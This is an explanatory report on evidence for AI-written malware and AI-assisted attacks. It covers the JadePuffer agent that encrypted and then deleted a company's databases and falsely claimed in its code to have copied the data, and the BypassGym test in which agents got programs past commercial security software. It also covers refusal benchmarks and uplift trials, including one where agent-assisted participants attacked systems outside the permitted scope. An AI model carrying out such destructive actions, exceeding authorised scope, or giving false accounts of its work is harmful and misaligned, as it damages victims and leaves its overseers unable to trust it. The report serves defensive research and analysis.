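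Security researchers criticised the paper in late October. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He noted that the paper described Emotet, a malware operation that had disappeared years earlier, as driven by AI. MIT Sloan had taken the paper down by 31 October. Michael Siegel, the lead author, told the press that a revised version was coming. He said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was growing, that someone should find a way to measure it and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable, but none depends on the 80% figure. Gooding also notes that Safe Security sells an AI-based product for assessing cyber risk, and that the paper urged companies to adopt AI for managing it.

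Some critics went too far in the other direction. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and dozens of people in the industry agreed. They probably described what they noticed accurately, but an incident responder who finds ransomware on a server has little chance of noticing that a model wrote it. Researchers had also identified the FunkSec ransomware as partly AI-written by then, so whether Beaumont was right depends on what counts as AI ransomware.

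### Two attacks from the summer of 2026

Unlike a file count or a telemetry count, a case study can show what AI-written code did in an actual attack and whether it made any difference. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes a break-in on 3 June 2026. The attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a script that mapped the accounts and computers on the network. About half an hour later, the attacker deployed a legitimate file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data.

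Huntress calls the script "undeniably" AI-generated, and the evidence in this case is strong. The script's title described it as fully fixed and 100% working, as if someone had kept sending error messages back to a chatbot. It tried five ways to find the same server and produced a neatly formatted report that a thief had little use for. The strongest sign is that the attacker left in an example server name that the user was supposed to replace.

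The script affected detection more than it affected the attack. Ready-made tools can map a network just as well, and the attacker used one later the same day to look for more files. But security products have signatures for those tools and could have had none for this new script, though Huntress expects behavioural detection to keep working. Huntress recovered the script from the victim's logs, and it would probably never have entered a malware repository if the firm had not investigated.

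AI carried out much more of the other attack, JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes it as the first documented case of a language model carrying out an extortion operation from beginning to end. Clark's team at the security firm Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code from the attack. These indicate that an agent broke into a server used for building AI applications, searched it for passwords and other secrets, and used that server to attack a second one, which held a company's production databases. There the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases.

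The evidence that a model controlled the attack is unusually good. The code was full of explanations of why each step was worth taking, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. When a login failed, the attacker produced a correct 15-line fix 31 seconds later. The attacker also responded sensibly to text planted on a machine, which an ordinary automated tool would not have understood.

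The ransomware was poorly designed for extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. Its ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that is used as an example throughout the currency's technical documentation but also belongs to an active wallet, so Clark could not determine whether the model had copied it from its training data or the attacker owned it. According to the agent's code, it had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Clark's team found no evidence of a copy. The agent's incompetence made the attack worse for the company, because the damage was permanent.

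Whether the attack was fully autonomous is disputed. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, who stresses that a person directed the model and appears to have been an amateur. Clark's account is consistent with this, because his team never discovered where the agent got the password for the database server, and a person may have supplied it. But Walton's point also makes the case more worrying in one respect, because an unskilled person apparently managed to destroy a company's databases.

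The first server may not have belonged to a real victim. Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" that captured the attacker's files, which suggests a decoy set up by Sysdig. He treats the database server as separate and calls it the victim's. On 20 July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported that the attacker had returned with ransomware designed to destroy AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* adds that this happened on the first server. If that server was a decoy, the second attack is good evidence of what the attacker wanted to do, but not of another victim.

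JadePuffer's first attack also shows a growing weakness in counts based on files. The agent wrote short pieces of code as it needed them and ran them immediately, so there was no finished program to upload to VirusTotal or look up in telemetry. Unit 42's method would have missed most of the attack, even with up-to-date records.

### More recent counts

Newer evidence suggests that such attacks are increasing but remain a small part of the malware problem. By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database of published reports, listed 289 attacks with stated or suspected AI use, including 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 attacks (16%) and 79 of the 2026 attacks (45%). The database grades 146 of the 289 as confirmed, usually because an AI company or investigator had direct evidence.

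The database's maintainers warn that it counts only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. Interest in the subject has grown along with the attacks, and 201 of the cases rest on a single independent publisher. The database also covers all kinds of AI-assisted attacks, many of which may not involve AI-written malware.

Ordinary malware still dominates the broader data. *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, reports more experimentation with AI-enabled malware in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But it also reports that attackers mostly used AI to improve existing malware and methods, and that five familiar malicious tools stayed in the top ten from one year to the next. These findings are consistent with Unit 42's and come from more recent data. They do not establish how much of the malware is AI-written, because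 an attacker can have a model modify an old program and analysts will still file the result under the old name.

ZeroFox, another threat intelligence firm, had not seen anyone selling ready-made kits for agent-run attacks when it assessed JadePuffer. Such kits would matter because they would let many criminals repeat what a few have managed so far. ZeroFox also considered the agents' code unreliable and expected more broken ransom demands.

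A better estimate would need evidence of both how malware was written and whose computers it reached. If an AI company gave security firms enough detail to recognise its banned users' programs, such as those from Anthropic's study of 832 accounts, the firms could search for them on their customers' computers. This would miss malware written with models outside the company's control, but it would not depend on criminals leaving signs of AI use, such as emoji, in their code.

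## How do researchers test whether models can build malware?

Records of real attacks include only those that somebody noticed, so researchers also test models directly. The simplest tests count how often a model refuses to write malware. More realistic ones check whether the code runs, whether scanners flag it and whether it works on a protected computer. In a study from November 2026, agents built on small, cheap models got programs past security software in most laboratory attempts. The most informative tests compare people with and without access to a model, but the controlled trials of this kind concern other hacking tasks, so they do not show how much a model helps someone write malware.

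### Whether the model refuses

In a refusal test, researchers send a model a fixed collection of malicious requests and count how many it declines. RMCBench (2024) was the first collection designed to measure whether models resist requests for malicious code. It tested 11 models with 473 requests, and the models refused 28.71% of the requests. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

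Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, review RMCBench and twelve other public collections, which contain between 100 and 12,662 requests. Refusal rates vary widely across them. The leading models of 2023 refused nearly every plain request in one collection, while a commercial model in a 2025 test refused 0.5% of the risky requests in another. The first collection covered malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation, and the second covered a single narrow kind of misuse, so the difference does not show that safeguards weakened between the two tests.

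Even within one collection, the mix of requests affects the overall refusal rate. RMCBench contains two kinds of request, and the 11 models refused 40.36% of one kind and 11.52% of the other. The same models would have refused about 37% of all requests if nine in ten had been of the first kind, and about 14% if nine in ten had been of the second.

### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

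A user can ask a model to write a keystroke logger, or to explain how keystroke loggers work. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), Young and Moody argue that a refusal rate covering both kinds of request can't be interpreted. A user can run a working program at once but would have to turn an explanation into a program first. Students and defenders also need such explanations for their work. A developer might therefore want its model to refuse the first request and answer the second.

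Suppose half the prompts in a collection ask for code and half ask for knowledge. A model that refuses every request for code but answers every question has a refusal rate of 50%. So does a model that writes all the requested malware but refuses to explain anything, though only the first behaves roughly as its developer would want.

Mixing the two kinds of request also distorts comparisons between collections. A model that refuses 95% of requests for knowledge and 25% of requests for code would refuse 39% of a collection where four fifths of the requests are for code, but 81% of one where only a fifth are. A 70-point difference between the two kinds of request is realistic. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models, all of which refused requests for code less often than matching requests for knowledge, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points.

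Researchers had five language models label 3,133 requests from four public collections as asking for either code or knowledge, with the majority deciding. All five models agreed on 69.3% of the requests. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.876. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, then repeated the test with 6,675 requests from eight collections, after replacing four of the five models. The new panel labelled 4,748 requests as asking for code and 1,923 as asking for knowledge. The two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the requests that both had judged.

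So the distinction does not depend on one particular set of judges, but it may depend on the judges being language models, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. A comparison with human judges would be a stronger test.

The second exercise also shows that mixing is not a problem in four of the eight sources, including RMCBench, where more than 99% of the requests asked for code. RMCBench's 28.71% is therefore a fairly clean measure of how often those 11 models refused to write malicious code, but comparing it with a rate from one of the mixed collections is misleading.

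### What a refusal rate leaves out

Somebody also has to decide which replies count as refusals. None of the thirteen collections reports how well independent judges agreed on this. But in a comparison on 300 replies for one collection, the best automated judge agreed with human experts about 80% of the time and the worst about 67%. With so much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models may come from the judge rather than the models.

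Sometimes a model neither refuses a request for malware nor really helps with it. In November 2025, the security company Netskope asked GPT-5 for a malicious script. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) reports that the model did not refuse but wrote a "safer" script that did the opposite of what the researchers had asked. Researchers who record only whether a model refused could count this as compliance, although the safeguard had worked.

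A model can also achieve a high refusal rate by refusing everything, including requests from defenders. In 2024, Meta therefore began using CyberSecEval, its series of tests, to measure how often models refuse harmless requests that look malicious.

Refusal rates usually describe single requests, but users can ask again. Ten of the thirteen collections test only a single request and reply. If a model refused 60% of requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried three times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

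### Whether the code works

A model can comply with a request for malware and still produce something useless, although Young and Moody describe code from a model as a ready-to-run weapon. JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents included in their review, records separately whether the agent complied and whether the result ran. In its simplest setting, agents accepted 61% of the malicious requests on average, but only 27% of the requests led to code that ran from beginning to end. Measuring refusals alone would have made these agents look more than twice as dangerous. Models also succeeded about 1.6 times as often inside an agent as when researchers sent them the request directly, so a test that uses only a chat window can underestimate what the same model does with tools.

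A program can also run without doing its job. Netskope had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 write a short script with one narrow function, and tested it 20 times in each of three computing environments. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer. GPT-4's scripts passed 18 times in one environment, 10 in another and 3 in the third, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as badly. Netskope concluded that such code was too unreliable for real attacks. That conclusion was already out of date when published, because in preliminary tests GPT-5 passed 18 out of 20 times in the environment where GPT-4 had passed 3 times.

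In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone with ordinary computer equipment could adapt a small open-weight model to write complete malicious scripts, without depending on a commercial provider. The scripts were in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows that attackers often use. The researchers gave such models written descriptions of existing malware and ran the resulting scripts in a sandbox, which is an isolated test system. They then compared the suspicious events that each script caused with those that the original malware caused.

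Their measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of events that both scripts caused divided by the number that at least one caused. If the original causes six events and the new script causes five of those and no others, the index is five sixths, or 83%. The median in the study was 84.5%, and 48.4% of the generated scripts matched the original's events completely. The text of the scripts often differed from the original even when the behaviour was the same, which would help an attacker evade signature detection more than behavioural detection.

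The study shows that small models can reproduce malware from good instructions, but not that they can design it. Analysts wrote the descriptions from finished malware and set out each script's operations step by step, which a novice could not have done. A person who already has the original gains little from the copy except its unfamiliar appearance. A close match in a sandbox also doesn't show whether the script would have survived on a computer with security software.

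### Whether scanners flag it

Many studies submit their samples to a scanning service such as VirusTotal, which is cheap and quick, but they interpret the results in opposite ways. RedCode, another of the collections in Young and Moody's review, uses VirusTotal to score whether an agent has produced harmful software, so it counts a detection as a success for the agent, whereas a study of evasion counts one as a failure. Researchers also can't tell from the scan whether an undetected file is excellent malware or a program that does nothing.

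Studies of evasion need a separate check that the program still works, and some use a sandbox for this. A scanning service mostly examines the file itself, so it is a poor test of whether security software would detect the program's behaviour. These services also pass uploaded files to security firms, as happened with New York University's PromptLock prototype, so a sample that goes undetected on the day of the test may trigger many alarms a month later.

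### Whether it works on a protected computer

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' programs on Windows machines running commercial security products. Each agent received a standard program for controlling a computer remotely and had to get it running on the protected machine. The agent's version first had to work on an unprotected machine, so that a broken file would not count as an undetected one. On the protected machine, it had to start, keep running and carry out a few harmless commands. After a failure, the agent received a report and could revise its work, for up to ten rounds.

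The researchers tested five lightweight models against six security products, using three of the standard programs, for a total of 90 runs. The agents succeeded in 71 runs (78.9%). When the researchers submitted the standard programs unmodified, only 3 of 18 attempts got through. The best model succeeded in 17 of its 18 runs, and the strongest product still let through 5 of the 15 runs against it.

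This is much better evidence than a scan, because the programs had to survive real security software and remain usable. But several features of the test make 78.9% a poor estimate of what would happen in an attack:

- The test took place in a laboratory. The security software had little more than a minute to react, no analyst was watching, and the agents could try repeatedly against the same product without anyone noticing.
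- The agents had expert help. Yuan and colleagues gave them a curated library of public knowledge about evading security software, and found that it supplied workable strategies. An attacker could assemble something similar, but a novice might not know what to look for.
- Alerts did not count as detection. If a product raised an alarm but did not stop the program, the agent succeeded. The researchers reason that an attacker may not care about an alert as long as the program works. That is true where nobody reads the alerts, but a company with a security team might disconnect the machine a few minutes later.
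- There was no human comparison group. The untouched programs are a weak substitute, since they are widely available and security firms have had every chance to study them. A person with the same library and ten rounds of feedback might also have succeeded in most runs.

The 90 runs are less varied than they may seem, because all five models faced the same 18 combinations of program and product. A weakness in one product could affect up to 15 results. However, the models tested were lightweight, and stronger ones would probably do better if they agreed to help.

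### Whether people do better with a model

Ideally, researchers measure uplift by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model, so that the two groups do not differ in skill or motivation. Several such trials on hacking appeared in 2026, with very different results.

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a study from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to leading models of the time. The challenges involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting security flaws. The differences between the groups in completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks,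 with or without AI.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. The novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with getting started than with finishing. Half of the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals slowed people down in this trial, and a refusal rate does not measure that delay.

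A non-significant result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. If 40% of the control group had completed an attack, a trial of this size would have needed a true uplift of about 22 percentage points to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Comparisons within a skill group are weaker still because each group has fewer people. Attacks that almost nobody completed provide little evidence about uplift in either direction.

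*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested whether code from mid-2025 models helps "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. The researchers divided each task into steps, which experts checked for feasibility, and measured how many steps each participant completed. Participants with model-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which treated each of the eight tasks as a separate result, also found that participants with the code did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. It estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference.

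Weaker participants gained the most, as in RAND's trial. Those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be regression to the mean, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time even without help.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest effect. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing, and randomly gave one member of each pair a coding agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical test network. Participants earned points for each security problem they demonstrated, with more for serious ones. Those with the agent averaged 65.95 points, compared with 26.75 for the others, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. In the internal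 part of the network, which was harder to reach, 65% of the people with the agent found a problem, compared with 15% of those without.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent by itself. It scored 76, above the average for either group of people, but never got into the internal network. People and agents together got further than the agent alone, at least with this model. People with the agent were also harder to control, and 15 of the 20 attacked systems outside the permitted area at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it.

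### Why the trials disagree

The two randomised trials differ in almost everything that could affect uplift. RAND's participants used 2025 models as chatbots and had to complete set attacks. Yu and colleagues' participants had an agent that could do the work itself, and they earned points for partial success. Yu and colleagues also chose their model partly because it did not often refuse to help with authorised testing. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap between the trials' results.

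The switch from chatbots to agents was probably a large part of it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which came out in June 2026, four weeks after RAND published its trial, tested Claude Code with newer models on the same challenges. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

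So the trial's result was out of date before it appeared, although it still describes what people could do with 2025 chatbots. The repeat had flaws of its own. One model used progress that another had left on a target system, so not every attempt started from the beginning. The targets also had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need them, because models have become too good at attacking systems that do not respond.

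Even very difficult tests now become outdated quickly. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

Larger comparisons are not randomised. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents. The AI teams completed significantly more of the challenges. But teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more skilled or committed.

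### What a malware trial would need

None of these trials measures how much a model helps people write malware. RAND's challenges were about breaking into systems, Yu and colleagues studied penetration testing, and Che and colleagues' average combines eight tasks. The human studies closest to malware tested how well people analyse programs, which helps defenders understand malware but is a different skill from writing it. In *REx86* (2025), cybersecurity students worked out what a malware sample did, some with a model and some without. In EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy: How Humans and AI Team Up in Reverse Engineering* (2025), 24 experts and 24 novices analysed unfamiliar programs, once with a model and once without, and the novices improved by about 98% with the model.

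The main difficulty is ethical, because a trial that taught dozens of novices to write malware would create some of the harm it was meant to measure. One proposed solution, reviewed on the public research-review site PREreview, is to use safe proxy tasks, in which participants write a harmless program that requires the same skills. The researchers would need evidence that success at the harmless task predicts success at the real one, perhaps from a few experts who attempted both in a closed laboratory.

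The same proposal calls for testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Testing AI alone matters because an agent may do as well by itself as with a novice in charge. In that case the novice's skill would hardly matter, and adding more novices to the trial would tell researchers little. The people without AI should have what a real attacker has, including something equivalent to a malware kit.

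The trial would also have to be large. If 40% of people succeed without a model and 50% succeed with one, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which is about five times the size of RAND's trial. Giving partial credit could reduce the number, as long as the researchers fixed the scoring system in advance. Scorers should not know who had AI. They should record whether each program ran on a protected computer, whether the security software stopped it and whether it raised an alert, so that readers can apply their own definition of detection.

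A biology trial shows why researchers should also keep transcripts of the conversations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice and that newer models were right more often. The trial's result may therefore not mean that text can't replace practical experience. If novices failed to write malware in a trial, transcripts would help show whether the model had given them bad code or they had failed to use good code. Failure caused by bad code would be less reassuring, because the next model may write better code.

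## When does a test result show a danger to defenders?

A test result shows a danger to defenders only if other evidence shows that attackers would use the tested ability, that they would gain from it, and that more victims would suffer before defences caught up. Researchers can show in a laboratory that a model writes working malware, but they can't show those three things there. By late 2026 there was good evidence that attackers used models and worked faster with them, but much weaker evidence that more of their attacks succeeded as a result. Government agencies still expect the threat to grow quickly, mostly for reasons that have little to do with malware tests.

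### From a working program to a harmed victim

Papers and company reports often move from a test result to a warning within a sentence or two. The argument in between has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. A model can produce working malware. Laboratory tests can establish this if the researchers check that the programs do their job.
2. The model gives some attackers uplift. This takes a comparison with people who have a search engine, a malware kit and whatever else attackers already use.
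3. Attackers use the model. The best evidence is AI companies' records of banned accounts and investigations of real break-ins.
4. More attacks succeed. This requires counts of victims over time, and some way to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.
5. Defenders cannot adjust in time. Here researchers would need to know how long security firms take to recognise a new program and how long organisations take to install fixes.

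If each of the five steps in the argument has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has only a 33% chance. But strong evidence of harm can make the earlier tests unnecessary. JadePuffer's agent has already destroyed a company's databases, so researchers don't need a laboratory test to show that an agent can do this, although one case doesn't show that successful attacks are becoming more common.

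Uplift also takes several forms. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth when it estimates how much AI helped an attacker. A trial that records only whether people finish a task would show no uplift for an expert who could already finish it without AI but finishes it ten times faster with AI.

Even a very strong test result can leave most of the argument that defenders are in danger unproven. In autumn 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the institute designed the network with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, and planted no flaw for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra breached the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6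 Sol never did.

No security team was defending the network. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than it had intended. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet basic security standards, and it expected that defenders could detect such attacks. KBY Technologies reports that the agency did not treat the result as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". This seems fair, because the test is strong evidence of what the models can do, but the danger to a real company also depends on how well it maintains its network and whether anyone monitors it.

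Warnings about AI-built malware usually rest on one or more of four claims: that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, that endless new variants defeat detection, that costs shift from attackers to defenders, and that technical sophistication no longer shows who is behind an attack. Each claim has some truth, but they concern different steps of the argument.

### Does AI lower the skill an attacker needs?

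The best evidence for this claim is people who achieved more than their apparent skill would have allowed, such as the activist who got into at least 14 organisations with Claude's help. Tests of agents also support it, since Claude Code solved all of RAND's hacking challenges from instructions that contained no real security knowledge. Attackers also no longer have to design their own systems of agents. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state group used such a system. It says this method has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, and that free software now reproduces much of it.

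The best reply is that skilled people still get far more out of the same models. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, attributed the growing risk of mass attacks to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Check Point's *The agentic era arrives* (2026) compares the developer of VoidLink, the framework for controlling Linux servers, with members of criminal forums. The developer used professional methods of AI-assisted programming and produced as much as a team, while the forum members improvised their requests and struggled.

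Check Point does not expect this difference to last, because the methods are public and spreading. That is plausible, since once somebody packages a method as a free download, other attackers can use it without having to learn it.

How much skill an attacker needs also depends on the victim. In his testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argues that AI will matter most for small and poorly funded organisations in sectors such as water, energy, health care and local government. Skilled attackers may have ignored these organisations because the reward did not justify the work. If AI agents do most of the work, the reward may be enough, even if novices gain nothing. Tests on well-protected machines would not show this danger.

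The claim is therefore better supported for break-ins than for malware. Novices could already buy malware kits, and no controlled trial has compared such a kit with a coding model.

### Can rebuilding malware outrun detection?

The evidence on new variants seems contradictory. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can, at least in theory, replace a detected tool faster than defenders can develop a new detection, as GTG-20006's agents were set up to do. Unit 42 argues, in effect, that AI changes how people write malware but not how it behaves, so existing defences still work. None of the AI-related samples it studied needed a new detection method. For example, static checks at first missed the fake recipe app, but behavioural detection and cloud analysis identified it.

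Some invented numbers show how both can be right. Suppose a security firm takes two days to notice a new tool and send its customers a signature. If the attacker then needs two weeks to build a replacement, the attacker has an unrecognised tool for two days out of every 16, or 12.5% of the time. If agents can rebuild the tool in an hour, that share rises to about 98%. Hiring more analysts would barely help, because the share would still be 92% if the firm produced signatures in half a day.

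If the firm's software responds to what the tool does, a new version that behaves the same way sets off the same alarm at once, so the attacker gains nothing by rebuilding it quickly. Anthropic is right about defences that depend on recognising known files, but Unit 42 is right about software like this as long as the new version keeps the old behaviour.

The main disagreement is about whether agents can change the behaviour too, and sometimes they can. In BypassGym, agents got programs past commercial security products in most runs, and those products did not rely only on static checks. Unit 42's claim that "the AI component does not evade detection" is therefore too strong, at least if it is meant as a general rule.

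But however attackers rebuild their programs, ransomware still has to encrypt files, and a spy still has to send the stolen data somewhere. The security firm Sophos (2026) describes an attacker whose agents cut weeks of manual trial and error to days, and who later deployed ransomware and stole data. The firm still concludes that AI has changed the speed of attacks more than their basic steps, because attackers have to get in, move between machines and take data out through channels that defenders can observe. Defenders may miss a rebuilt program in its first few minutes on a computer and still detect it when it encrypts files or sends out data. BypassGym did not test this, because its programs only had to carry out a few harmless commands.

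Unit 42's records also end before the cases that worry Anthropic. To settle the matter, someone would have to measure how long successive versions of a tool survive on computers with behavioural detection. Anthropic can see some attackers rebuilding their tools, and security firms can see the alerts, so they would probably have to do this together.

### Ten times as many samples

Attackers may not need better malware if they can make much more of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers used to release 1,000 samples a year and 2% of them harmed a victim, or 20 successful attacks. With coding models they release 10,000 samples a year, but each is less likely to succeed.

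| New success rate per sample | Successful attacks per year | Change from the original 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | Harm rises |
| 0.2% | 20 | Harm stays level |
| 0.1% | 10 | Harm falls |

With ten times as many samples, the number of victims stays the same only if the success rate falls to a tenth of what it was. Any smaller fall means more victims. If the rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, defenders stop 99.5% of samples instead of 98%, but the number of victims rises by 150%. Even if AI had not raised malware's success rate, as SecurityWeek's headline about the Unit 42 study suggested, it could still have made defenders worse off.

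The table assumes that a successful attack does as much damage as before. If AI-written malware did half as much damage on average, perhaps because attackers used it on smaller companies, total harm would stay the same at a success rate of 0.4%. Clumsy ransomware like JadePuffer's could instead raise the average, because the damage it does can be permanent.

The danger also depends on how different the new samples are from each other. Suppose the extra 9,000 are all variants of one program, and a single behavioural detection stops them all. The original 1,000 still cause 20 successful attacks, so the harm is unchanged, even though the number of samples has grown tenfold and the average success rate has fallen tenfold, to 0.2%. Anyone who relied on only one of those figures would misjudge the danger. Studies should therefore report the number of successful attacks and the number of genuinely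 different programs, as well as the percentage that defenders stopped.

### Who pays, and who gains from the same models?

Anthropic writes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders" because agents can now rebuild a detected tool cheaply. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy was $168, which also suggests that the technical work has become cheap, though a criminal still has to find victims, collect the money and avoid arrest. The NCSC attributes the low cost to ready-made attack software, cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

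Defenders can use the same models. Meserole describes models as potential "friendly attackers" that find flaws before criminals do, and says they can also write and test fixes, sort through alerts and generate rules for detecting new attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces its joint work with the NCSC, also suggests using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection. Defenders also benefit from scale, because a security firm can develop one good behavioural detection and send it to all its customers.

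Some of these gains are already visible. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The British government planned a four-week pilot of AI tools but extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives the best argument that defenders will nevertheless gain less than attackers for now. Martin (2026) reports his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Attackers can usually tell whether something worked, because malware either connects back to them or it doesn't. Agents do well with such clear feedback, and if an attempt fails, they lose little by trying again.

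A defender's agent often can't verify whether it has made a network safer, and it works on systems that people are using. If it installs a faulty fix or blocks the wrong connection, it may shut down the company it protects. A person therefore has to review each action and take responsibility for it, which uses up much of the time the agent saved. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts.

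This argument applies less to finding flaws in software before its release, because nobody depends on the program yet. Once software is in use, a fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it can also help attackers. Google found a server on which an agent was turning newly published fixes into working attacks. A company that installs fixes within hours may be safer as a result, but a small hospital that takes three months may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

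The NCSC has expressed both views. Six weeks after Chismon's warning, it wrote in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what behaviour is acceptable. It added that this advantage "is not a given", according to Martin. The two views are compatible if Chismon's warning is about the next few years and the review is about what defenders could eventually achieve. The burden therefore does seem to be shifting towards defenders at the moment, especially those who are slow to fix their systems, but this need not be permanent.

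### Does sophistication still show who is behind an attack?

Analysts used to take polished, custom-made malware as a sign of a state or a large criminal group. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, and VoidLink is good evidence for this, because experts first attributed it to an advanced group when it was one person's work. Martin reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the same ready-made agent framework. A state group may therefore also now look much like any other attacker.

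Investigators have always considered more than a malware's sophistication when working out who is behind an attack. Anthropic connected GTG-20006 to Russian espionage through an operator's language, the group's choice of targets and its way of working. AI makes advanced malware easier to write, but a thief still has no reason to read the email of Ukrainian drone manufacturers, so the choice of targets still helps investigators tell spies from thieves.

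The claim has little bearing on whether more attacks succeed, because security software blocks a program regardless of who sent it. It matters more after a break-in. A victim who knows the intruder is a spy will look for months of quiet theft, while one who expects an extortionist will check the backups first. Governments also need to know whom to blame. Analysts who keep treating sophistication as a sign of a state attacker will overestimate how many states are attacking.

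### How official and industry bodies judge the threat

Official warnings are more confident than the malware studies, partly because they concern cyberattacks in general. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (22 June 2026) is a three-page statement signed by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). They expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also said that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks.

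The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' statement never mentions malware and contains no data or probabilities. It is written for business leaders and mostly urges them to do familiar things sooner, such as installing fixes, replacing unsupported systems and rehearsing their response to a break-in. The agencies also want defenders to use AI themselves. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise says effective security controls remain the best defence. The Five Eyes agencies may have classified evidence for their timeline, but outsiders can't assess it.

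Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took a slightly calmer view. He told the subcommittee that the threat is real but "easy to sensationalize and overstate", and that recent models had followed a long-standing trend. Early in 2025, for example, researchers forecast that models would score 87% on a programming test by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. The progress was therefore foreseeable, but steady progress can still become dangerous once models are good enough to carry out whole attacks.

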